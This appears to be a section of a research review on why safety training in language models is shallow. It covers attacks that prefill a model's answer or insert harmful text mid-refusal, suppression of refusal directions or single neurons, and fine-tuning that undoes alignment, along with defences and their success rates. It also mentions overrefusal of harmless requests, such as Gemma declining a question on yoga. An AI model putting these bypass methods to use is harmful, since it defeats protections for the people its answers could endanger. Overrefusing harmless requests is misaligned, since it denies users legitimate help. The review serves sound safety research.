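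Lyu's group replies that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do equally well. That seems right. If a model splits its probability between "assist" and "help", it is already refusing, and training on the exact word teaches it phrasing rather than safety. This supports the intuition but not the theorem, which is about exact tokens. The theorem also requires the learning rate to shrink as the number of training steps grows. This caps the total change in the parameters, which is part of why later positions stay near the base model in the proof.

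When a model learns to imitate refusals, every later token it trains on follows a refusing opening. Even a strong gradient on those tokens would teach it how to word a refusal, and only indirectly what to do after a harmful opening. For supervised fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues' simpler explanation, that the training data contain no harmful openings, therefore accounts for most of the effect. The gradient argument adds more for DPO, which also trains on rejected answers. In safety training these are harmful texts, and the base model predicts their later tokens fairly well too, so training at first acts mainly on the early ones.

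### Harm can resume after a long refusal

Models can still produce harmful answers after refusing at length, so the first few tokens are not the only weak point. Lyu and colleagues placed a short passage of harmful text partway through a refusal and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B both went on to produce harmful answers in more than 75 percent of cases.

The researchers conclude that depth is an incomplete goal, and that a model must learn to abandon a harmful direction wherever it arises. This result is still consistent with shallow alignment. If safety training leaves the later positions almost unchanged, we would expect the model to follow the most recent text there, whether that text refuses or complies. But the experiment shows that securing a longer stretch at the start of the answer isn't enough to keep the rest safe.

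### Training a model to recover

To supply the missing examples, Qi and colleagues wrote training texts in which an answer begins harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal, sometimes in mid-sentence. Ordinary data lack such texts because no human writer would produce them. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the cases the refusal came immediately, and in the other half it came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. To keep the model useful, they also included harmless requests paired with its original answers.

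With 5 harmful tokens in place, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. The training also helped against attacks it had not included. The success rate of an automated search for harmful inputs fell from 36.5 to 18.4 percent on the HEx-PHI requests, and the success rate of repeated sampling under varied settings fell from 54.9 to 11.3 percent. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 51.8 to 49.5, and none of its scores on five other tests fell by more than half a point. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, and the researchers warn that attackers may find ways around the new defence.

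Lyu and colleagues extended the idea to harmful text anywhere in the answer. For each training example, they tried 32 positions within a refusal, picked the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text, and trained the model to return to the refusal from there. They compared the result with further training on ordinary refusals and with a version of the earlier remedy. The table shows the share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers that were harmful. The ranges cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

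| Further training on | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text within a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Recovery from harm within a refusal | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

The first row is perhaps the most instructive. The model got more of the usual safety training and still complied in at least three quarters of cases, so the problem was not a shortage of refusals in the training data.

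Learning to recover from a harmful start also protects a model against harm in the middle of an answer, but less well. Lyu and colleagues say the training transfers poorly, though for the shortest passages it cut harmful answers within a refusal from 76.6 to 18.4 percent. Protection also weakened in a related situation for R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against one type of attack. In Gemma 2 9B, transfer in the other direction was also partial. Training on harm within refusals left it with 13.8 to 29.2 percent harmful answers after a harmful start, compared with 7.1 to 22.6 percent for the training aimed at that case.

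The newer training also cut the success rate of an automated input-search attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.5 to 2.5 percent over 200 HarmBench requests. But none of these methods eliminates the weakness. Longer harmful passages still succeed more often, and at 100 tokens about a fifth of harmful starts succeed on Llama 2, whichever kind of recovery the model was trained on.

### Is the training signal too weak, or just missing?

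Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give a different reason for shallow alignment in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that the training signal is weaker for later tokens because of their position itself. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many parts of the answer. A late token contributes only to its own prediction and depends on a long context that dilutes its signal. On their account, safety training starts to change the model's preferences but leaves the change incomplete in the later parts of the answer.

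The two accounts differ on how much a model should learn from an unexpected token late in an answer. On Lyu and colleagues' account, it should learn a great deal from such a token wherever it appears, while on the account based on position it should learn little. The recovery training favours the first account, because it places an unexpected refusal up to 100 tokens into an answer and a few hundred examples are enough to change the model's behaviour. Pretraining also favours it, since it uses the same token-by-token loss and still teaches models to write coherently thousands of tokens into a document.

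Bach and colleagues look for the unfinished learning by counting "base-favored tokens", which get a higher probability from the base model than from the aligned model. They found more of them in harmful contexts than in harmless ones, roughly 45 against 30 at the start of an answer and 35 against 25 later. This count is hard to read as a measure of incomplete learning, because probabilities add up to one, so any two models that differ must each give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. The count is also highest at the start, where safety training has changed the model most. Most of the tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words, and the comparison paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the aligned version of the older Llama 3, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety.

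Their remedy works better than their explanation. It penalises base-favored tokens in harmful contexts during further training, while the model imitates a teacher that exaggerates the difference between the aligned and base versions. After a harmful start, harmful answers fell as follows:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
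| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

No score on five general tests dropped by more than 1.2 points. On Llama 2, the earlier recovery training did almost as well, at 0.8 percent. The Qwen 2.5 result is a useful caution because most of this research has relied on Llama 2, which was by far the easiest of the four models to protect.

### The weakness in current models

When Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, introduced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). About two weeks later, the non-profit research institute FAR.AI published a test of the model's refusals. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that the model complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests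 for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4 percent when the researchers began its answer for it.

The higher rate is a maximum, not an average, and a model with reduced hacking ability may agree to help with a cyberattack and then do it badly. Even so, the higher rate is more than 300 times the lower one, and a developer who tested only direct requests would have seen only the lower one. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out more than a year after Qi and colleagues published their remedy, but we can't tell from the test whether Moonshot tried something similar.

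The weakness is not unique to Kimi. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found it in every open-weight model family tested. Larger models were not generally more resistant, although some newer reasoning models were.

Closed models are harder to judge. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. But the ranking covers all of a company's safeguards together, and a company that hosts its own model can stop users from writing any part of the answer. A model with a strong score might therefore have deep alignment, or it might have shallow alignment that the tests never exposed.

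### Does reasoning before the answer help?

Reasoning models write out a train of thought before they answer, which should give them a chance to notice that a request is harmful. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier that used a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether it would eventually refuse. Given one request the model refused and one it answered, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 84 to 95 percent of the time. The first word of the reasoning predicted almost nothing; the information was in the internal state and emerged as the model finished reading the request.

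Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision isn't necessarily a bad one, because many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. So they also checked whether the reasoning could still change the outcome. They cut each train of thought off after its first fifth and sampled eight final answers from that point. They measured disagreement among these answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This value is 1 when refusals and compliance are equally common and 0 when all the answers agree. The average was already below 0.2, which is about the value when 95 percent of answers agree.

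Turning on reasoning did not change the usual outcome for 70 to 97 percent of requests. Where it did, it made none of the four models better overall. GPT-OSS-20B refused more requests, including harmless ones, and the other three complied with more, including harmful ones. The written reasoning can also look more thoughtful than it is, since about 74 percent of the passages that seemed to reverse a decision came when the outcome was already nearly fixed.

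These results make one of the findings from Bach and colleagues harder to interpret. After their training, Qwen 3 8B discussed safety in 60 percent of its answers to harmful starts, up from 38 percent, and the number of safe answers that included such a discussion rose from 9 to 196 out of 384. They take this as a sign that the model now deliberates before it acts, and it may. But before the training, 136 of the 145 answers that discussed safety were still harmful, so discussing safety didn't guarantee a safe answer. The training might have made both safe answers and talk of safety more common without one causing the other.

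Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, use "shallow" in another sense, for refusals triggered by surface signs of harm without any reasoning about why a request is harmful. They switched off the attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) that seemed most important for reasoning in Llama-2-7B-Chat and a version of Mistral 7B. Classifiers applied to the models' internal states then did no better than chance at separating true answers from false ones, but still separated harmful from safe text almost perfectly. The drop to chance was small, since accuracy on the reasoning task had started only a little above 60 percent, and recognising harmful text is not the same as refusing to produce it.

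Their training results are stronger evidence that reasoning can help. Hu and colleagues trained one version of the Llama 2 7B base model on ordinary safety examples and another on examples that explain the reasons for each answer. Across requests that used unusual styles, persuasion, encodings or other languages, the average attack success rate was 26 percent for the first version and 7.6 percent for the second. The two versions scored about equally on general tasks, but those scores don't measure whether a model has also begun to refuse harmless requests. Ri and colleagues found that several existing methods meant to make reasoning models deliberate about safety largely had the effect of making them refuse harmless requests.

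## Does safety training remove harmful knowledge from the model?

A model that refuses to explain lock-picking may have lost the knowledge or may still have it. The attacks described so far suggest that the knowledge remains, but they show only what a model writes. Researchers have also compared models' parameters and internal states before and after training. Their results suggest that safety training mostly changes how a model tends to use its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. However, the evidence is better for swearing and general knowledge than for dangerous knowledge.

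Harmful knowledge can "remain" in a model in three senses. It is stored if the parameters encode it, and reachable if some input, or some small change inside the model, can bring it out. The model is disposed to use it if it tends to produce it in response to ordinary requests. Suppose a model learned from a locksmith's manual in pretraining and refuses every plain question about locks, but explains them once someone has written the start of its answer. The knowledge is stored and reachable, but the model isn't disposed to use it. Extracting knowledge shows that the model had it, unless the prompt supplied it, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

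### What researchers measure inside a model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Unlike the parameters, the activations depend on the input. GPT-2 Medium, a small model from OpenAI, has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers for each token.

Such a list also defines a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. Researchers have found directions for truth, humour and sentiment, and shifting the activations along one of them can change the output accordingly. They compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

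Part of each update comes from a block of neurons. If x stands for the current activations, the block adds

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x).$$

The parameter vector k_i determines which inputs activate neuron i, and the parameter vector v_i, called its value vector, is what the neuron adds. The neuron's activation, m_i, sets how much of v_i it adds. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks most negative ones to nearly zero. If v_i makes insults more likely, training can stop the insults by changing v_i, which would destroy at least some of the ability to insult, or by keeping m_i small, which would leave that ability intact.

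Researchers use activation patching to test whether certain neurons account for the effect of training. They run the original model but give those neurons the activations they have in the trained model. If this changes the output as much as training did, those neurons account for the effect.

### How training makes a model less toxic

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied how direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, which separated toxic from harmless online comments with 94 percent accuracy. The probe's weights give a direction for toxicity, and the researchers looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed the same way. Many of those vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors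 from the activations in the last layer cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

DPO cut the score to 0.208, yet all the parameters, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their originals. The toxic neurons activated less because small changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in x, away from the region where those neurons activate. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability rather than removed it.

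The cosine similarity alone would not prove this, because the same experiment shows that tiny changes to the parameters can halve a model's toxicity, and such changes might also destroy a capability. The paper's better evidence is that a small alteration inside the trained model, without any retraining, brought the toxicity score back up to 0.458. DPO had therefore changed what the model tended to produce, but toxic language remained stored in it, and anyone with access to the parameters could reach it.

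On this account, DPO would work mainly by reducing the activations of a few toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this with activation patching in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each model, they patched in post-DPO activations for only the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity direction. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 1.

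| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The toxic neurons thus account for between 2.5 and 24 percent of DPO's effect, with the highest share in the model that Lee and colleagues had studied. Yang and colleagues also tested a narrower set of neurons that plainly promote toxic words. Llama 3.1 8B has seven of these, and changing only them lowered its score from 0.496 to 0.491.

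The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. For most neurons, the average shift ranged from 0.66 percent in Llama to 16.7 percent in Mistral. Only 52 to 58 percent of neurons shifted in a direction that lowers toxicity. The others shifted in a direction that raises it, and the improvement is the net result. Patching in only the helpful shifts brought toxicity close to DPO's level in Llama and Gemma, and below it in the other two models. This is unsurprising, since the patched neurons, about half of the total, were selected because they had shifted in the helpful direction, but it confirms that the effect is the sum of many small contributions.

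Yang and colleagues also found that the value vectors had barely changed, with cosine similarities of 0.99. Their correction therefore concerns how the bypass works, and the conclusion that DPO leaves the capability in place still stands. They also infer that DPO only thinly masks toxicity, so that a small disruption anywhere in the model might bring it back. This is conjecture, and the opposite seems about as plausible, because if hundreds of thousands of neurons each contribute a little, damaging a few should have little effect.

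Both groups suspect that the KL penalty makes the changes so small and widespread. They may be right, but the penalty acts on the model's output probabilities, not directly on its parameters, and cautious training settings could have much the same effect.

A larger reservation is that both studies trained base models only to avoid toxic language, and neither tested a chatbot that had learned to refuse. Toxicity is also more a habit of speech than a body of knowledge, so the scores mainly measure how a model tends to speak.

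### Does refusal depend on one direction?

Refusal in chatbots at first seemed to have a simple mechanism. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the internal activations on which refusal largely depends. When they suppressed it, the models answered harmful requests that they normally refuse. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

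Suppressing the refusal direction hardly affected general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Llama 3 70B scored 79.9 percent normally and 79.8 percent without it. Among the largest models of the five families, the biggest drop was 1.4 points. So a model can lose its tendency to refuse and keep what it knows. But MMLU doesn't specifically test dangerous knowledge, and the study's harmfulness ratings, like HarmBench scores generally, measure willingness to answer, not how useful the answers are.

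An ordinary chatbot user can't alter activations, but some jailbreaks appear to have a similar effect. In the smallest Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that one jailbreak input lowered activity along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random text of the same length did not. This result comes from one input on one model, but it suggests how a prompt alone can give users access to material the model would otherwise withhold.

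Some of the study's other results fit less well with the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. Without the refusal direction, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9 percent of 159 HarmBench requests. Still without that direction, but with its usual system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer that includes safety guidelines), it gave harmful answers to only 4.4 percent. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models, but at least in Llama 2, something besides the refusal direction could still prevent harmful answers.

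Suppressing the direction also lowered the largest models' scores by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found directions that control refusal about as well but lower TruthfulQA scores by 40 percent less on average, so the original direction probably represents something besides refusal.

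Wollschläger and colleagues also found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusal, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Two directions at right angles can still interact because later layers mix them, so the researchers counted directions as independent only if suppressing one left activity along the other unchanged in every layer. Several directions met this test. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing more of them together weakened refusal further, and suppressing four had a greater effect than suppressing the original direction. Prompts can affect these directions too: inputs designed to lower activity along one of them jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that using the same example answers in every search may have hidden even more distinct mechanisms.

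In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models, from refusals of hate speech to replies that a question is too vague to answer. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet strengthening almost any of them made the models refuse more requests of every sort, harmful or not. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusals. For example, one direction produced moral objections, and another produced reminders that the model isn't human.

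This uniformity is partly a ceiling effect, because most directions in the main results were strong enough to make the models refuse nearly everything. Suppressing the directions shows the differences between them more clearly. In Gemma 2 9B, suppressing the direction for any one kind of refusal reversed at most 14 percent of refusals on a common set of harmful requests, while suppressing a direction drawn from all 11 kinds reversed 81 percent. Joad and colleagues attribute this difference to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus specialised features for particular topics and styles. If they are right, the direction Arditi and colleagues found captures much of the shared core but misses some of the other features.

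### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues left open whether the direction they found represents refusal or something like danger. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Activations at the last token of the user's request cluster by whether the request is harmful, even when the model goes on to answer a harmful request. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the request, cluster by whether the model will refuse.

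To check that the two directions also have different effects, the researchers gave the model harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first result is more informative. "No" is the right answer for a harmless request, but a refusal can also begin with "No", so a push towards refusing could produce it whether or not the model's assessment had changed. A reader of the group's forum post about the paper raised a related objection, that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work rather shallowly, by making refusal words more likely.

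If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still recognises the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues report that some jailbreaks do this. On Qwen2, a detector based on the model's internal representation of harmfulness recognised 75 percent of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, but describes jailbreaks as suppressing both before the model begins to answer. Jailbreaks may differ in whether they suppress the representation of harmfulness.

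These experiments show that a model can give a harmful answer even when it represents the request as dangerous. They don't measure harmful knowledge, because a model can represent a request as dangerous without having the knowledge needed to fulfil it.

### Does safety sit in a few parameters?

Several groups report that very small parts of a model carry its safety behaviour. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) sums up earlier studies as finding that safety mechanisms rely on less than 1 percent of parameters. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identified neurons in each language that respond to harmful requests but not to ordinary text. Disabling them made attacks succeed much more often, while disabling the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. Languages with fewer of these neurons also had weaker safeguards. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass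 Safety Alignment* (2026) found that interfering with one neuron, out of hundreds of thousands or more, was enough to defeat safety training in seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

Disabling these few components shows that the behaviour depends on them, but it doesn't establish that safety training is located there. Removing a fuse can darken a whole house even though the fuse doesn't produce the light. The comparison with random neurons rules out the possibility that any damage would have the same effect, but it doesn't show that the important neurons work alone.

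Some evidence also suggests that the refusal mechanism is redundant. Joad and colleagues cite a study that found "hydra" features, which contribute to refusal only after other features earlier in the model are suppressed. If such backups are common, the features that matter most in an intact model are only part of the mechanism.

Toxicity seems even less localized. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained toxicity probes at many layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Most pairs of probes from different layers had cosine similarities below 0.5, so the direction for toxicity changes considerably across layers. In the layer whose probe weights they plotted, many dimensions contributed to the direction and no small group dominated. They see this as one reason why changing a single neuron is unlikely to be enough to control toxicity.

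These findings conflict less than they seem to. Refusing is largely one decision at the start of an answer, as the work on shallow alignment suggests, and one decision can easily depend on a small part of the model. Avoiding toxic language, by contrast, affects word choice throughout a text. The studies also had different aims. Yang and colleagues looked for the places where training had changed a model, while the studies of safety neurons looked for the places where interference breaks its behaviour, and these needn't be the same. Ulurmak and Kurban rightly treat accounts of this kind as hypotheses about particular models and interventions.

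### Evidence about dangerous knowledge itself

Researchers can find the parts of a model that control refusal without learning whether safety training removed its harmful knowledge. If it did, an aligned model should do worse than its base model on questions about dangerous subjects, even with refusals removed. Arditi and colleagues instead compared aligned models with altered versions of the same models. Both had already gone through safety training, so the comparison can't settle whether that training removed knowledge, even general knowledge.

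Researchers can test for hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test covering areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which uses WMDP questions with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, reports that a model is less likely to refuse when it has to answer with a letter. A multiple-choice score is therefore some evidence of the knowledge a model has stored and can reach in that format, but little evidence of whether it would help someone who asks openly. The score may also overstate how much the model could usefully explain, since picking the right option is easier than writing out a working procedure.

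The closest thing to a comparison between base and aligned models concerns ordinary facts. According to Atil and colleagues, a 2025 study by Du and others found that models store factual knowledge in largely the same places after the later stages of training. The direction for truthfulness also changes little, while the refusal directions change substantially. This is what we would expect if later training taught models when to refuse without changing their knowledge. The study measures storage more directly than any test of a model's answers could. It is still an inference that instructions for making a weapon behave like any other fact, but a reasonable one, because the way a model stores a fact doesn't obviously depend on whether the fact is dangerous.

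The results on toxicity are weaker evidence about dangerous knowledge. Atil and colleagues found that a method designed to make models forget hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent, while a method aimed at the toxicity directions in several layers reduced it by 6 to 24 percent. Models seem to represent toxicity and hazardous knowledge quite differently, so the survival of toxic value vectors in GPT-2 doesn't by itself show that knowledge of weapons survives in a modern chatbot.

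Refusal may not be entirely new to the aligned model either. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models already refused a fair number of requests and refusal directions carried over between base and chat models. This is slightly in tension with the finding that those directions change substantially in later training, but training could both strengthen an existing tendency and reshape it. If so, pretraining supplies some of the refusals as well as the harmful knowledge, and safety training changes the balance between them.

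## Why does further training undo alignment so quickly?

A few small adjustments to a model's parameters can undo most of its safety training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and measured how often it answered test requests harmfully. The rate rose from 1.5 percent before this training to 22.4 percent after two gradient steps (rounds of adjustment, each using at most 64 examples), 76.4 percent after four, and 87.9 percent after six. The training changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most, as we would expect if alignment is shallow.

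Training a model on harmful answers should make it more harmful, so only the speed of the change is surprising. But training on harmless data can have much the same effect, which is harder to explain. One proposed explanation is the large amount of pretraining data, and another is the way safety depends on the model's parameters.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that language models are elastic, meaning that a little further training moves an aligned model back towards its pretrained behaviour. They treat training as data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones. A token with probability p needs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 4 bits for 1/16. Better prediction shortens the code, so code length measures how well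 the model fits a dataset.

Their theorem concerns a large dataset D₁, which stands for pretraining, a small dataset D₂, which stands for alignment, and a still smaller one, D₃, which disturbs the model. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure the model's fit to the first two, then as D₃ grows,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}.$$

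The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The disturbance falls on each dataset in inverse proportion to its size.

If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data and the constant is 1, a disturbance that adds 0.001 bits per token to the code for pretraining text adds 1 bit per token to the code for alignment text. A token's probability would then drop from 80 percent to 79.9 percent in the pretraining text, and from 80 percent to 40 percent in the alignment text.

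Ji and colleagues compare the effect of further training to two springs joined end to end. When you pull on them, the stiff spring stretches less than the soft one, and stiffness times stretch is the same for both. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and the dataset corresponds to stretch.

### Do the theorem's assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that text consists of only two tokens, 0 and 1. This is harmless, since any vocabulary can be written in binary. It also assumes that the probabilities of answers follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory, but the inverse proportion doesn't actually need it. If a model already fits two datasets jointly as well as possible, a small change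 can't shorten the total code, so to a first approximation any loss on one dataset cancels a gain on the other. Writing L₁ and L₂ for the code lengths per token,

$$k\,dL_1+dL_2=0.$$

The change per token is k times as large on the small dataset, whatever the distribution.

This argument also shows that the theorem is wrong to have both fits moving in the same direction, since the two changes must have opposite signs. The published proof drops a term that is as large as its result for the larger dataset. In the example, if encoding alignment text takes 1 more bit per token, encoding pretraining text must take 0.001 fewer. That is consistent with a return to pretraining, but the disturbance can just as easily push the other way. Suppose a certain request is refused 10 percent of the time in pretraining text and 90 percent of the time in alignment text. A model fitted to the 1,000 to 1 mixture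 refuses it about 10.1 percent of the time. Adding unrelated data with a 50 percent refusal rate makes the model refuse more often, which improves its fit to the alignment data.

A model that refuses 10 percent of the time has hardly learned to refuse. This points to the most serious problem, which is that the theorem describes a model trained on all the data at once, but developers train in stages. During later fine-tuning, the training algorithm uses only the new examples. The size of the pretraining corpus can then matter only through how pretraining shaped the parameters, which the theorem doesn't model.

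The theorem also treats the datasets as separate and statistically independent. But pretraining text contains refusals too, so a model that gets better at predicting one dataset can get better at predicting the other.

### Resistance and rebound

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem because they did train models in stages. Ji and colleagues first looked for resistance, a tendency of pretrained models to keep their original behaviour. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets, saving a copy of each model after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and vice versa.

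Going backwards gave a lower training loss than going forwards in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large, as with Llama 2 7B on general instructions (0.167 backwards and 0.235 forwards), and sometimes tiny, as with Llama 2 13B on safety data (0.2320 and 0.2327). But the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the two directions used different answers. None of the saved copies was the base model, so the test doesn't directly measure a return to pretraining.

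To look for rebound, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Performance dropped quickly and then levelled off. Almost any training would produce that curve, because the gradients shrink as a model gets closer to its new target. More distinctively, models with more safe training started out better and ended up worse. Neither ordinary learning nor the theorem obviously explains this. Under the theorem, more alignment data means a smaller k, which should make alignment more durable.

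Rebound also grew with model size. Larger Qwen models (of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) lost their training faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama versions pretrained on more text (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens) showed the same pattern. Ji and colleagues conclude that elasticity increases with model size and with pretraining. However, larger and better-trained models tend to learn anything from fewer examples, so they may just have learned the harmful behaviour faster. In a reversed version of the film-review test, models trained on negative reviews also changed quickly when the researchers switched to positive ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

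Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later measured the return to pretraining more directly in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by the size of the gradient each produced.

| Model | Examples used | KL divergence from pretrained model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 15.1% |
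| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium gradients | 0.68 | 4.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Medium gradients | 0.18 | 5.8% |

The examples that did more damage also left the models closer to their pretrained versions, which is probably the best evidence for elasticity so far. But the examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, where an aligned model would normally write at length, so the models may partly have been returning to a terser style. Bach and colleagues also checked whether large gradients pointed towards the pretrained parameters. They found a modest tendency in the last layer (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers.

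### The geometry of collapse

Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples can break a model's safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 ordinary instructions, and the attack success rate rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 7.3 to 63.6 percent.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training updates start out harmless to alignment because they barely affect the directions safety depends on, but that they don't stay harmless. If safety depended on 10 directions in a space of a billion parameters, a random update would put only about a hundred-millionth of its squared length into those directions, so it should hardly ever undo alignment.

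Their account uses the Fisher information matrix, F, which records how strongly a model's probabilities respond to a small change of the parameters in each direction. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by Δθ, the loss of alignment is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta.$$

Springer and colleagues assume that F is large in only a few directions, and that the fine-tuning gradient g at first has almost no component in them. They also assume that the gradient turns towards those directions as training proceeds, which they call curvature coupling. After training for a time t, the parameters have moved by

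$$\theta(t)-\theta^{*}=-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g+\dots$$

Movement in the sensitive directions comes from the second term, not the first, so it grows with t². The loss of alignment depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴, and training for twice as long makes it 16 times as large.

Under a fourth-power law, damage grows slowly at first and then accelerates sharply, which could explain why safety seems intact for a while and then collapses. The law fits harmful training less well, because there the gradient should point into the sensitive directions from the start, and the same theory then predicts that damage grows with t². In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the rate of harmful answers had risen by 21 percentage points after two steps and by 75 after four. That is a ratio of 3.6, much closer to the 4 predicted by t² growth than to the 16 predicted by t⁴ growth. This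 check is rough, since the rate of harmful answers isn't the same quantity as the theory's loss and can't exceed 100 percent.

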